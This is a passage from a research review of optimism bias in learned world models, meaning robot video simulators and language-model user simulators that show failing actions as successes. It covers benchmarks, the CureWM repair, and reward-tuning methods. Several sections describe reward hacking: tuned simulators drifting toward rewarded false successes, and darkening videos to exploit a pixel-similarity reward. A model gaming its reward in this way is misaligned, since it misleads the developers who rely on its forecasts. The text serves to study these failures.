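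The evidence for this drop is fairly weak. The 14B model scored 12.8 both before and after the same step, although it had little room to fall. The test also seems small, because all but one of the failure-preservation scores are multiples of 1/39. With about 39 clips per model, the 2B result would be a fall from 19 preserved failures to 9. Before the GR-1 training, the 2B model also rarely completed a task even when given good commands, so some of its "preserved" failures may be clips that would have failed regardless of the commands. Yang and colleagues give this warning about Wan 2.1, which has the best score in the table. In one of their examples, its clip of the unaltered task already fails, so it has no success to repeat.

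### Problems with the judge and the altered actions

A vision-language model, InternVL3-78B, produced the failure-preservation scores by comparing seven late frames of the altered clip with the matching frames of the unaltered one and labeling each pair "same" or "different". Four or more "same" labels count as optimism. The comparison doesn't test whether the robot completed the task, so two clips that both show it dropping the cup would count as optimistic.

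The judge agreed with people on 87.8% of 294 labelled clips, after Yang and colleagues left out the borderline cases. Agreement was much worse for some models than for others. Of the clips that people had called optimistic, the judge caught 89% for DreamDojo-14B and 78% for DreamDojo-2B, but only a third for Happy Horse, so Happy Horse's 56.4 is probably too generous. *Optimism Bias World Model Benchmark* (2026), a dataset for training such judges on clips from DreamDojo, Happy Horse and Wan 2.1, lists a best AUC of 0.598 with the same vision-language model, which saw whole clips side by side instead of single late frames. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but 0.598 is close to chance, and the contrast suggests that the result depends heavily on how the question is put to the judge.

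Human labels don't resolve the question because the paper's pilot study reports inconsistent figures. Happy Horse shows optimism in 62.1% of clips according to the text but 35.7% according to the pilot's table, and there are similar conflicts for other models. The main table has faults but is more reliable.

A deeper problem is that Yang and colleagues assume their alterations always cause failure because they were designed to. When Xu and colleagues ran the same six kinds of alteration in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator, 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences still completed the task. In one set of trials on a real Franka arm, all ten wrist-tilt sequences succeeded at the highest severity. Approach overshoot and contact oscillation, the alterations that MiraBench's annotators most often found models ignoring, caused failure in only 12% and 26% of the LIBERO runs, respectively. The robots,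 tasks and severities differ from MiraBench's, so these rates can't be used to correct its scores. But some predictions that MiraBench counts as optimistic may correctly show a clumsy movement succeeding.

Other evidence doesn't rest on that assumption. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much small scene changes altered a policy's success rate in a conventional simulator. On one set of tasks, 95.2% of the responses from seven learned simulators understated that change.

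### CureWM

Xu and colleagues avoid guessing at outcomes by executing every altered sequence used in their main tests. Their repair method, CureWM, splits a successful demonstration into approach, grasp, carry and place, and picks a moment to intervene. It leaves the actions before that moment unchanged and applies one of MiraBench's alterations to the rest, at a range of severities. The researchers then run each sequence from the demonstration's starting situation, in simulation or on the robot, and label it with the actual outcome. They include a type of alteration in the training data only if its overall failure rate never falls as severity rises.

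Fine-tuning uses the original training data plus both the failures and the surviving successes, and it keeps the model's original loss. The added data gives the model examples that demonstrations lack, in which different actions in nearly the same situation lead to different results.

The main experiments use Cosmos Policy, a single network that predicts actions, future images and a value representing expected success. Xu and colleagues don't treat this value as a calibrated probability. They call a forecast optimistic when a failed sequence gets a value above 0.5. They also report the success–failure value gap, the average value of successful sequences minus that of their failed counterparts.

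For LIBERO-Goal, one of four groups of LIBERO tasks, CureWM added 242 failures and 580 successes to 2,000 official records. The released model gave a value above 0.5 to 79% of 484 failing sequences, and its AUROC was 0.497, which is chance. A lack of failures can't fully explain these results, because the official records already included 300 failed policy rollouts.

The next table compares CureWM with a baseline trained for the same number of additional steps on the official data alone. A false alarm is a successful sequence with a value of 0.5 or less. The altered sequences used in training came only from LIBERO-Goal, so the other three groups test transfer.

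| Tasks | Optimism, baseline → CureWM | AUROC, baseline → CureWM | False alarms, baseline → CureWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

The 30.2% comes from the best of four training runs, which ranged from 30% to 43% and averaged 38%. Even the worst run is far below the baseline. On LIBERO-Goal, the gap between the average values of successes and failures rose from 0.003 to 0.282, because the average for failures fell from 0.602 to 0.300 while the average for successes fell only from 0.605 to 0.582.

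The model learned more than which alterations usually fail. Among sequences with the same alteration at the same severity, average AUROC still rose from 0.537 to 0.714. The gains varied by alteration. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips but stayed at about 0.5 for contact oscillation. For wrist tilt it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms also rose, from 35% to 68% of successes.

Most of the test demonstrations also appear in the official training data, which makes this an easier test than one with new demonstrations. Only 53 of the 484 failures come from demonstrations that no model had trained on. Optimism on those failures fell from 28% to 11%, but they come from just three demonstrations.

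The generated images improved less than the values. On 231 of the failures, the share with optimistic values fell from 73% to 28%, while the share with success-like images fell only from 56% to 45%. Under wrist tilt, 82% of failures still looked like successes after the repair. Anyone who scores a policy by watching the generated video would miss much of the benefit.

### Altered demonstrations or real policy failures

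Making counterfactual actions takes extra work, and a developer might prefer to run a policy and collect its failures. Xu and colleagues tried this by running the released policy for 8,000 episodes. They got 238 failures, more than half of them on two of the ten tasks. They then trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 counterfactual failures. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same successful sequences and the same number of training steps.

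Adding the policy failures to the training data lowered optimism from 79% to 67%, but mostly by lowering forecasts for successes as well as failures. The average value fell from 0.594 to 0.545 for failures and from 0.597 to 0.559 for successes, which left a gap of 0.014. With counterfactual failures, optimism fell to 47% and the gap reached 0.124. Repeating the 300 failures already in the official data only lowered optimism to 78%.

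Shared starting actions may explain the advantage. A counterfactual sequence matches its source up to the intervention, whereas none of the 140 policy failures began with exactly the same action as its successful counterpart, where one existed. But the test also favoured CureWM, because all 484 test failures were counterfactuals of the kind it had trained on. The result might have been different on fresh policy mistakes, which are what a simulator has to predict when it is used to evaluate a policy.

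Other groups use both kinds of data. *WorldGuide* (2026) combines failures caused by noisy control and scripted errors with failures from partly trained policies, on the grounds that the latter tend to occur near the line between success and failure. Wang and colleagues likewise add failed runs from a physics simulator to their demonstrations.

### Results on a real robot arm

Xu and colleagues repeated the repair on a Franka arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. This time the simulator was Ctrl-World, which generates video and has no value output. They first adapted it to the scene using only successful demonstrations. They then measured the distance between compressed images to compare its predictions for 71 failed sequences with the recorded success and the recorded failure. For 65 of the 71, the prediction was closer to the success.

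The repair used 90 failed sequences, 24 successful wrist-tilt sequences and 31 ordinary successes. The baseline trained for the same number of steps on the 31 ordinary successes alone. Across two evaluations with 15 failing sequences each, the baseline produced success-like predictions for 27 of the 30 sequences, and CureWM did so for 10. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.90. The baseline trained on far fewer distinct recordings, but adding the 24 wrist-tilt successes to its training data did not reduce its optimism in the first evaluation, where all 15 failures still looked like successes.

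Distance between compressed images is a crude measure of success, so three people also watched clips from the first evaluation without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they saw success in 8 of 15 failing sequences from the scene-adapted model and in none of the 15 from CureWM. The distance measure had counted 13 and 6, so it overstated both models' optimism, but people could see the improvement too. The improvement also seems to be specific to the task. When Xu and colleagues moved to picking up a cube, repairing the simulator with cube data helped, but the earlier repair on the cup did not.

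### Low optimism can be mere pessimism

On LIBERO-10, which consists of longer tasks, the model predicted failure for almost every sequence. It gave an optimistic value to only 2.5% of failing sequences, the lowest rate in the table, but it also gave a value of 0.5 or less to 99% of the sequences that succeeded. Its AUROC of about 0.49 shows that the values carried no useful information about which sequences would work.

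The way the model learned its values probably explains the low numbers, although Xu and colleagues don't test this. The training target for a success shrinks by 1% for every step that remains, so a certain success 69 steps away has a target just under 0.5. In a long task, a threshold of 0.5 can therefore classify even a confident forecast of success as a failure. Moving the threshold would change both the optimism and the false alarms, but not the AUROC, which would stay at chance.

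Bad labels can produce the same illusion. Xu and colleagues labelled all the altered sequences as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. Optimism on the training failures fell to 10%, compared with 17% for CureWM with correct labels, but the average value of successful actions also dropped, to 0.147. On held-out sequences, the model trained on these labels did much worse, with 58% optimism and a value gap of 0.103. A developer who assumed that every altered action fails, and checked only optimism on the training data, would have picked the wrong model.

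### When repair made the robot worse

Better forecasts didn't reliably give better control. On LIBERO, average task success was 96.8% for the baseline and 96.6% for CureWM. The drop was much larger in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. After 5,000 steps of training with altered grasping sequences, the value gap rose from 0.017 to 0.067, but success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, and success at closing a double door fell from 30 to 23. With longer training, successes rose to 26 and 29, while the value gap shrank to 0.034.

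Cosmos Policy uses one network for forecasting and acting, so failed sequences can teach it to repeat the failed actions. When Xu and colleagues removed the action-prediction loss on those sequences, door closing returned to 30 of 30, but drawer opening reached only 20. Copying failed actions therefore seems to be part of the problem. A simulator with a separate policy would avoid this copying.

Adding drawer and door sequences to the training data gave the best failure detection, raising AUROC from 0.634 to 0.839, but the robot still succeeded with only 25 drawers and 26 doors. Xu and colleagues also used the repaired values to choose among candidate actions and found no statistically significant gain in task success.

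## Preference-tuned video world models and what their rewards favour

MiraBench and CureWM tested simulators trained only on recordings. Other groups have further tuned video simulators with rewards, which could make false successes more or less common. In their survey of video models, Li and colleagues classify tuning methods by how the training works and put all preference- and reward-based methods in one family. Two methods in that family can still bias forecasts in opposite directions, because the bias depends on which of an action's possible futures score higher.

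To assess the risk of optimism, it is more useful to sort the methods by what earns a high score and what information the scorer receives. The table does this for one case, in which the commanded movement misses a cup but the original simulator sometimes shows the cup rising.

| What earns reward | What the scorer receives | Predicted effect on the false success |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | Video and instruction | More likely, if the clip looks natural |
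| Good appearance and a match to the text | Video and prompt | More likely, if the prompt names the result |
| Agreement with a recording | Video and recorded outcome | Less likely, if the data include such misses |
| Agreement with the actions | Video and commanded actions | Little change, if the arm moves as commanded |
| Absence of visible defects | Video alone | Less likely, if the clip looks impossible |

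### Rewards for completing the task

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboAlign-R1* that a predicted video can closely resemble a recording and still get the task wrong. Their simulator predicts the frames that follow from a camera image and the robot's actions. They therefore tune it for qualities that image-similarity measures miss, including whether the robot follows a written instruction.

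The researchers first train a large judge on 10,000 video-instruction pairs. The judge is Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before giving six scores. About 1,450 of the videos are real recordings, 3,550 are recordings the researchers deliberately spoiled, for instance by shuffling frames or cutting off the end, and 5,000 come from video models. Fixed rules score the spoiled videos, and human annotators score the generated ones.

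The next table lists the six criteria. Its last three columns show the rubric applied by hand to three invented clips. All three clips are for the same commanded movement, which misses the cup.

| Criterion | Maximum | Accurate miss | Cup rises untouched | Arm shifts course and lifts the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Manipulation success | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
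| Action–outcome consistency | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Temporal consistency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contact realism | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Physics adherence | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

The rubric deducts about as many points for a crude false success as it awards for the apparent result, so the accurate miss scores slightly higher. The third clip scores highest. It shows a natural grasp, and its only fault is that the arm doesn't make the commanded movement. The judge can't detect this because it receives the instruction, the first frame and eight frames sampled from the video, but not the actions. Its "action–outcome consistency" score compares the outcome with the movement visible in the clip.

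The judge needs about 2.8 seconds per video, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Wu, Li and colleagues therefore train a much smaller model, with 98 million parameters, to reproduce the judge's scores in about 20 milliseconds. Like the judge, this model receives only the instruction and eight frames. It returns six numbers between 0 and 1, and their weighted sum is the reward.

GRPO then tunes the simulator against that reward, with a KL penalty. Suppose the simulator generates eight rollouts of the movement that misses. Seven show the miss and score 7, while one shows the arm shifting course and scores 10. GRPO normalises the scores within the group, giving the false success an advantage of +2.65 and each accurate rollout −0.38. The update therefore shifts probability from the accurate rollouts to the false success. A gap of a tenth of a point would give the same advantages, because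 dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. In a real group, the rollouts would also differ in sharpness and smoothness, which would weaken the effect.

The tilt formula predicts the same direction. If the six criteria had equal weights adding up to one, the third clip would score 0.22 higher than the accurate miss. At β = 0.1, a simulator that originally showed the false success in 10% of rollouts and the miss in the rest would then show the false success in 51%. The weights and β are invented, but any positive weight on manipulation success makes the false success more likely as long as the clip looks natural.

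Wu, Li and colleagues guard against one kind of reward hacking. As tuning proceeds, the large judge scores fresh rollouts, and the small reward model trains on those scores. This raised the final total from 8.09 to 8.52 out of 10 and manipulation success from 1.58 to 1.72 out of 2. The retraining corrects the small model where it has drifted from the large one, but it can't correct a fault the two share, and neither is given the actions.

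The tuned simulator scored 8.52, compared with 7.74 for the best rival, iVideoGPT, and 6.84 for Kling 2.6, the best commercial video model tested. Wu, Li and colleagues used the same judge to train the reward model and to produce these scores, so they added a small blinded study with human raters. The raters preferred the tuned simulator's videos to iVideoGPT's in 67% of comparisons overall and in 69% on task success.

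These gains don't show whether the simulator became more optimistic. Real videos in the benchmark receive full marks, including 2 out of 2 for manipulation success, so the evaluation treats every real attempt as successful. On such attempts, a simulator that shows success more often is also more accurate. The image measures support the view that tuning improved accuracy, since the tuned simulator's videos were closer to the recordings than any rival's on both robot datasets tested. But a simulator could match those recordings well and still show failed attempts as successes.

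None of RoboAlign-R1's four main experiments uses actions chosen to fail, and Wu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that downstream policy improvement "remains to be validated". In theory, RoboAlign-R1's reward is the one that most clearly encourages false success, but nobody has measured whether it does so in practice.

### Rewards for appearance and for matching the text

NVIDIA tuned the 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Predict2.5, a general video model for robotics and driving, for 256 steps against the reward model VideoAlign. VideoAlign gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matches its text prompt. For each prompt, the model generated eight videos, and a method based on GRPO made the better-scoring ones more likely.

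None of the three scores measures success directly, but the text score may do so indirectly. A typical robot prompt describes an apple ending up in a bowl, and a video in which the apple lands beside the bowl matches that prompt less well. If so, the tilt would raise the probability of success whenever the prompt includes the goal. This is an inference from what the score measures, and NVIDIA did not test it.

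Showing an apple in a bowl is an error when the model's input is a series of movements that would drop the apple, but not when its only instruction is a prompt asking for that video. NVIDIA has also adapted Cosmos-Predict2.5 to take robot actions, and tested that version by comparing generated videos with 100 recordings. It used measures of image and video similarity, which do little to detect false success.

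The reported scores give some reason to doubt that the text reward had much effect. When the model started from an image, as a robot simulator does, tuning the final version raised motion quality from −0.82 to −0.68 and visual quality from −0.52 to −0.44, but text match stayed at 1.57. When it started from text alone, text match rose slightly, from 1.69 to 1.75. These scores are averages over many kinds of video, so they may not show a change in the robot clips.

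To limit reward hacking, NVIDIA also kept training the model on its fine-tuning videos with the ordinary diffusion loss during reinforcement learning. The standard recipe keeps a tuned model close to its earlier forecasts, whereas this loss pulls its forecasts toward the frequency of outcomes in the videos. If those videos mostly show robots succeeding, the loss itself pushes the model toward predicting success.

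Ye, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-Training*, tuned MineWorld and NFD, two Minecraft simulators that take keyboard and mouse actions. They used the average of VideoAlign's visual and motion scores as the reward, leaving out the text score. To measure how well the videos followed the actions, they used a separate model to infer the actions from each video. After tuning, the agreement between inferred and actual actions, measured by F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.70 to 0.73 for MineWorld and fell from 0.77 to 0.76 for NFD.

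A reward for appearance did not make either simulator noticeably worse at following its inputs. Ye and colleagues attribute the small effect to the human ratings behind VideoAlign, since people find subtle differences in motion hard to see. The result counts against the idea that any preference tuning will weaken a simulator's response to actions. It isn't direct evidence about false success, because the test has no tasks that the player can fail.

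### Rewards for agreeing with a recording

A developer can avoid preferences by rewarding a prediction for matching what happened. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for both text and video. Like RoboAlign-R1, it uses GRPO with a KL penalty, but its reward comes from a fixed comparison with the recorded next state.

In the text experiments, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters simulates 31 text games. It reads the game's description, the current state and an action, then writes the next state. Under the simplest reward, the model scores 1 if the state, the game's reward and the completion flag are all exactly right, and 0 otherwise. Wu, Yin and colleagues report accuracy separately for actions that change the state and those that don't.

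| Model | State unchanged | State changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Tuned with the 0/1 reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| Tuned with a task-specific reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

Most of the gain came from actions that change nothing. The tilt formula may explain part of this, because an accuracy reward favours the more common outcome, and the table's averages imply that about 59% of the test cases were unchanged. A model could raise its score on those cases by predicting "no change" more often. Accuracy on changed states rose too, so this can't be the whole explanation, but in either case the model did not shift toward predicting that actions work.

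The results on web pages are similar. The model predicts which items on a page will change after a click, and its reward is the F1 score against the real changes. After tuning, 73% of its predicted changes really occurred, up from 49%. When a web agent used the simulator to compare possible actions before taking one, its success rate rose from 12.1% to 14.3%. This modest gain is evidence that tuning a simulator for accuracy can help the agent that uses it.

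For robot video, the reward is the similarity between predicted and recorded frames. Wu, Yin and colleagues report a 9.2% relative improvement in LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, after a few hundred tuning steps.

This reward also favours the more common outcome, and does so more strongly when the outcomes look more different. If an action succeeds in a share s of its recordings, and the success and failure videos differ by a distance d, tuning changes the log-odds of success by d(2s − 1)/β.

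For a cup that occupies a small part of the image, d is small. Most of the reward then depends on the arm, the background and the lighting, so getting the cup right adds little to it. Ye and colleagues tried a similar reward in Minecraft, based on pixel differences and LPIPS, and it went wrong more directly. Some of the training footage was dark, and the tuned simulators learned to darken their videos. NFD's image-quality score fell from 0.692 to 0.645, while its F1 for following actions stayed at 0.77.

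The larger limitation is that this kind of reward needs a recording of the outcome, so it cannot score predictions for an altered action that nobody has carried out. If nearly all the recordings are successes, s is close to 1 and the reward reinforces the optimism already in the data. Adding recordings of failed actions, as CureWM does, would help here too.

### Rewards for agreeing with the actions

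Ye and colleagues propose RLIR, a method whose reward needs no recorded outcome. The simulator generates a video from a known series of actions, an inverse dynamics model infers the actions from that video, and the reward is the share of frames where the inferred actions match the original ones. The inverse dynamics model learned from 2,000 hours of Minecraft play.

The next table compares three rewards on simulators of similar size. The first row for each simulator shows the original model. FVD measures how far a set of generated videos is from a set of real ones, so lower is better.

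| Simulator | Reward | F1 for following actions | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineWorld | None | 0.70 | 231 |
| MineWorld | Image similarity | 0.71 | 228 |
| MineWorld | VideoAlign | 0.73 | 219 |
| MineWorld | Inverse dynamics | 0.81 | 207 |
| NFD | None | 0.77 | 184 |
| NFD | Image similarity | 0.77 | 193 |
| NFD | VideoAlign | 0.76 | 181 |
| NFD | Inverse dynamics | 0.83 | 180 |

The F1 comparison favours RLIR because an inverse dynamics model supplies both the reward and the test. FVD, which doesn't depend on that model, also improved, and human raters who saw ten videos from each simulator preferred the tuned versions. The inverse dynamics model reaches an F1 of only 0.87 on real videos, so the tuned simulators have little room left to improve on this measure.

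For a robot, this reward would close the loophole in RoboAlign-R1. If the simulator moved the arm toward the cup when the commands sent it elsewhere, the inverse model would recover actions that didn't match the commands, and the reward would drop. But a video in which the gripper closes beside the cup, exactly as commanded, and the cup rises anyway could still earn the full reward. If the inverse model can read the arm's movement equally well in successes and failures, tilting the simulator toward this reward doesn't change its forecast of success.

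However, the inverse model may also use cues from objects. Ye and colleagues edited a Minecraft video to remove the cracks that appear in a tree trunk when a player hits it. The action the model recovered changed from "attack" to "attack, back", although the player's movement was the same. Such cues help in Minecraft because hitting a trunk reliably cracks it.

On a robot, the same sensitivity might cause optimism. A weak grip and a firm grip can look identical until the object slips. If an inverse model has learned only from successful demonstrations, it may treat a lifted cup as evidence that the gripper closed properly. A simulator could then get a higher reward by showing the cup being lifted. Ye and colleagues tested only Minecraft, so this is a guess, but a developer could check it by running the inverse model on real recordings of slips.

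### Penalties for visible defects

The best evidence that human judgements can reduce optimism comes from *DreamTrue*, whose reward does not depend on the goal. Annotators watched generated robot videos and marked defects in the robot's body, in the objects, and in the interaction between them. An object that rises after the gripper has missed it is an interaction defect. The released collection covers about 44,900 videos and includes 30,400 defect labels.

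The developers used 36,493 of the videos to train and test a reward model built on Qwen3.5-9B. The training set mixes real recordings, which count as free of defects, with predictions from DreamTrue and seven other simulators. More than a third of its videos show predictions for altered actions. The reward model estimates the probability of each kind of defect, and a lower probability gives a higher reward.

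This reward model gets even less information than RoboAlign-R1's. Its input is the video and a fixed prompt, without the actions or the instruction. Leaving out the instruction helps here, because the model can't reward a clip for reaching a goal that isn't in its input. It scores whether the clip is physically believable, so a video that accurately shows a failed attempt can receive a perfect score.

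A reward computed without the actions could still leave the loophole of the shifted arm. DreamTrue largely closes it in the simulator by drawing the robot in the commanded positions and including those drawings in the simulator's input. A separate score for how closely the gripper's path matches the commanded one stayed high, at 0.874 before tuning and 0.883 after. The arm therefore follows the commands, and the reward mainly affects what happens to the objects.

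To find cases where the simulator might go wrong, the developers take a recorded movement, shift the gripper's final position and compute a new path from the same start. They keep the path only if the robot could physically follow it, but nobody has to carry out the altered movement. The simulator generates a group of videos for each path, and reinforcement learning favours those with fewer predicted defects. Unaltered movements have a recording, so the simulator also gets a smaller reward for matching it.

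The tilt formula predicts that this reward will move forecasts in different directions for different actions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gripper misses but the original simulator shows the cup rising in 40% of rollouts, and that the reward model flags 90% of those false successes as defective but only 10% of the accurate misses. If each flag subtracts one point from the reward and β is 0.5, the share of false successes falls to 14%. If the gripper visibly holds the cup, a video in which the cup stays on the table looks wrong, so the forecast of success rises. A penalty for defects can therefore make the simulator better at telling good grasps from bad ones, whereas a reward for success raises the log-odds of success for every action.

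The developers altered 160 recorded movements from 54 tasks on the AgiBot robot and measured a large change between the simulator before and after tuning. Three annotators, who did not know which model had made each video, checked the results.

| Result on altered movements | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Videos with interaction defects | 48.12% | 6.25% |
| Videos with object defects | 31.88% | 3.12% |

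The number of videos with interaction defects fell from 77 to 10, far more than chance would explain. But this doesn't directly measure a fall in false successes, because the category covers any implausible contact, including false failures such as a firmly gripped object that doesn't move. It also leaves out false successes that look natural, such as a weak grip that holds when it should slip, both before and after tuning. And since no robot performed the altered movements, nobody knows which would have succeeded. The developers acknowledge a related weakness, that a hidden contact can lead the model to reward a plausible but incorrect outcome.

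A simulator can also achieve a low defect rate without tuning. GE-Sim 2.0 showed interaction defects in 7.5% of the same tests, which is statistically hard to distinguish from DreamTrue's 6.25%.

A second experiment in *DreamTrue* does measure success. The developers gave two learned simulators the recorded actions from 240 runs by four VLA policies. The runs came from RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional physics simulator, and covered three two-armed tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, handing over a block and placing a pair of shoes. People then judged whether the generated videos showed success. RoboTwin's own outcomes, 96 successes and 144 failures, served as the ground truth.

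| Measure | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Successes shown (true number 96) | 109 | 97 |
| False successes, out of 144 failures | 26 | 12 |
| Missed successes, out of 96 | 13 | 11 |
| Average error in success rate | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Average bias in success rate | +5.42 points | +0.42 points |

The average error covers 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting, each with ten runs. DreamTrue still shows success for 12 of the 144 failures, but its missed successes nearly cancel these out, so its average error shows almost no overall optimism. It also misses slightly fewer successes than Ctrl-World, so its lower count of false successes isn't just a result of predicting failure more often.

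The baseline in that comparison is Ctrl-World, a different simulator, rather than untuned DreamTrue. The fall from 12.92 to 7.08 points therefore reflects both tuning and every other difference between the two models, such as DreamTrue's better camera calibration and the RoboTwin recordings in its training data. Running the same 240 action sequences through untuned DreamTrue would have separated these effects with little extra work. The defect study does isolate the effect of tuning but, unlike the policy study, has no true outcomes to compare against.

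### The missing controlled experiment

None of these papers reports a direct test of the central worry. Such a test would count one simulator's false successes on actions known to fail, before and after tuning it toward task success. The defect study in *DreamTrue* comes closest, but its reward favours believable contact over task success.

Such an experiment should start from a single simulator that responds to robot actions and has seen some failures in training. If it already showed success for nearly every failing action, tuning would have little room to make it worse. The researchers would then make several copies and train each on the same starting images and actions:

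- one with a reward for task success that sees only the instruction and the video, as in RoboAlign-R1
- one with the same reward model, which also receives the commanded actions
- one with a penalty for visible defects
- one with the success scores shuffled at random among the videos in each group
- one with the original likelihood loss and no reward, for the same number of steps

The copy with shuffled scores would show how much of any change comes from reinforcement learning itself, since its reward favours no outcome. The last copy would show the effect of further training on the same footage, which matters because DreamDojo's 2B model seemed to become more optimistic after ordinary supervised training on successful recordings. The researchers should also repeat the training with the success reward at several values of β. If the tilt is responsible, false successes should become more common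 as β falls, provided training runs long enough to approach the optimum.

The test actions need known outcomes. Running each one several times on a robot, or in a physics simulator with some randomness, would give a success rate to compare with the forecast. The set should include successes and failures from the same starting situations, and real policy mistakes as well as altered demonstrations. The results should be judged by people who don't know which copy made each video, not by the reward model, because it was used in the tuning.

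To detect a rise in false successes from 20% to 30%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, the researchers would need about 290 failing sequences for each copy, which is manageable. They might need fewer if they tested every copy on the same sequences. They should also report missed successes and AUROC, to rule out mere pessimism.

Much of the material already exists. Xu and colleagues' 1,680 altered LIBERO sequences have known outcomes, and the largest share of RoboAlign-R1's judging data, 3,800 of the 10,000 pairs, also comes from LIBERO. A group with both could first run a smaller check, without tuning anything, by generating several videos for each failing LIBERO sequence, having people mark the false successes, and seeing whether RoboAlign-R1's reward model scores them above the accurate failures. If it does, the group would know before starting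 reinforcement learning that the reward favours false success.

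## Language models as simulators before and after preference tuning

Nobody has run that controlled experiment on a robot simulator, but language models allow something close to it. Many developers release both a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a tuned version that follows instructions. Researchers can have both simulate the same person or software and compare each simulation with what really happened.

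Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, call this kind of simulator a text world model. It might predict a webpage after a click, the output of a terminal command or a user's reply. When a language model simulates a user, the assistant's messages are the actions and the user's replies are the outcomes. When it simulates an office calendar, the action might be a command to book a meeting, and the outcome is a confirmation or an error message. A user simulator is optimistic if assistants succeed with it more often than they do with real people.

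A difference between a base model and its final version may not come from preference tuning, because developers usually apply other kinds of training too. They typically train the base model on example answers, then apply preference tuning, and often add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models after individual stages, which would let researchers separate the effects, but most studies compare only the base and final models.

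### Predicting what people do

The largest comparison comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants press one key if a string of letters is an English word and another if it isn't. One participant rejected "seaplane", and a good simulator of people has to give some probability to mistakes like that.

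The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to each response a participant actually gave. They compared base models with their tuned counterparts in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, and the base models almost always predicted better. Instruction-tuned models were worse by an average effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.11, reasoning models by 0.14 and models with added vision by 0.07. Cohen's d is the difference divided by the spread of the data, and researchers conventionally call anything below about 0.2 small. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, however, the loss grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

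These figures can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because reasoning and vision models have usually been instruction-tuned as well. Instruction tuning usually combines training on example answers with training on preferences.

They also measure fidelity rather than optimism, so a model would lose points for predicting too many failures as well as too many successes. If tuning had only made the models more certain, their top predictions would have stayed the same and been right just as often. Accuracy fell, so tuning must also have changed which response the models gave the highest probability. The losses were largest in language and reasoning tasks, and Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the human errors that base models had picked up. If they are right, a tuned model playing a student would solve too many problems, which would be optimism in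 the strict sense. Comparing the number of correct answers each model predicts with the number participants gave would test this directly.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found a more mixed effect in *SIMBENCH*. They asked 45 models to predict how a described group of people would divide over a multiple-choice question, using 20 datasets that range from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. An exact forecast scores 100, and a forecast no better than an even split scores 0. If 70% of a group answer yes, a forecast of 60% is half as far off as an even split and scores about 50. A forecast of 90% picks the right majority but scores about 0, because it is as far off as an even split.

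In 13 pairs of base and tuned models, the effect of tuning depended on how much people disagreed. Where nearly everyone gave the same answer, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. Above that, tuning lowered the score. For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of roughly 76% to 24%. A robot's grasp that works three times in four is about as uncertain, but nobody has shown that the same threshold applies to physical outcomes.

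Hu and colleagues also estimated the two effects separately. Tuned models spread their forecasts less widely, which lowered their scores by an average of 1.74 points. The other effects of tuning, probably including better interpretation of the instructions, raised scores by 6.46. The narrower spread favours whichever answer is already more common, as a reward for accuracy does, so it isn't optimism in itself.

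The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Binz and colleagues gave each model a participant's earlier responses and measured the probabilities it assigned to the next one, which is much like ordinary text prediction. Hu and colleagues gave the models only a description of the group. They measured the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to write out percentages, because each type performed best that way. Part of the tuned models' advantage therefore comes from being able to answer an unusual request, and the comparison changes the method of measurement along with the model.

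On SimBench, a version of OLMo-2-32B released after DPO scored 19.8, compared with 15.9 for the base model. A preference-tuned model can therefore be the better simulator overall, although the difference also reflects the supervised training that came before DPO.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) makes a much smaller comparison, using whole conversations. The researchers took real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had language models play the user with the same goals. Another model described each user's behaviour, such as how fully they stated their request and how they reacted to the answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them.

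On writing tasks, the tuned Qwen3.5-4B diverged from real users by 0.609 and its base version by 0.557. Two sets of real users diverged from each other by 0.020, so using the base model closed about 9% of the gap between the tuned model and that level. Mehri and colleagues call the result preliminary because it covers one pair of models and one kind of task. The result also doesn't show whether the tuned model was easier for an assistant to satisfy.

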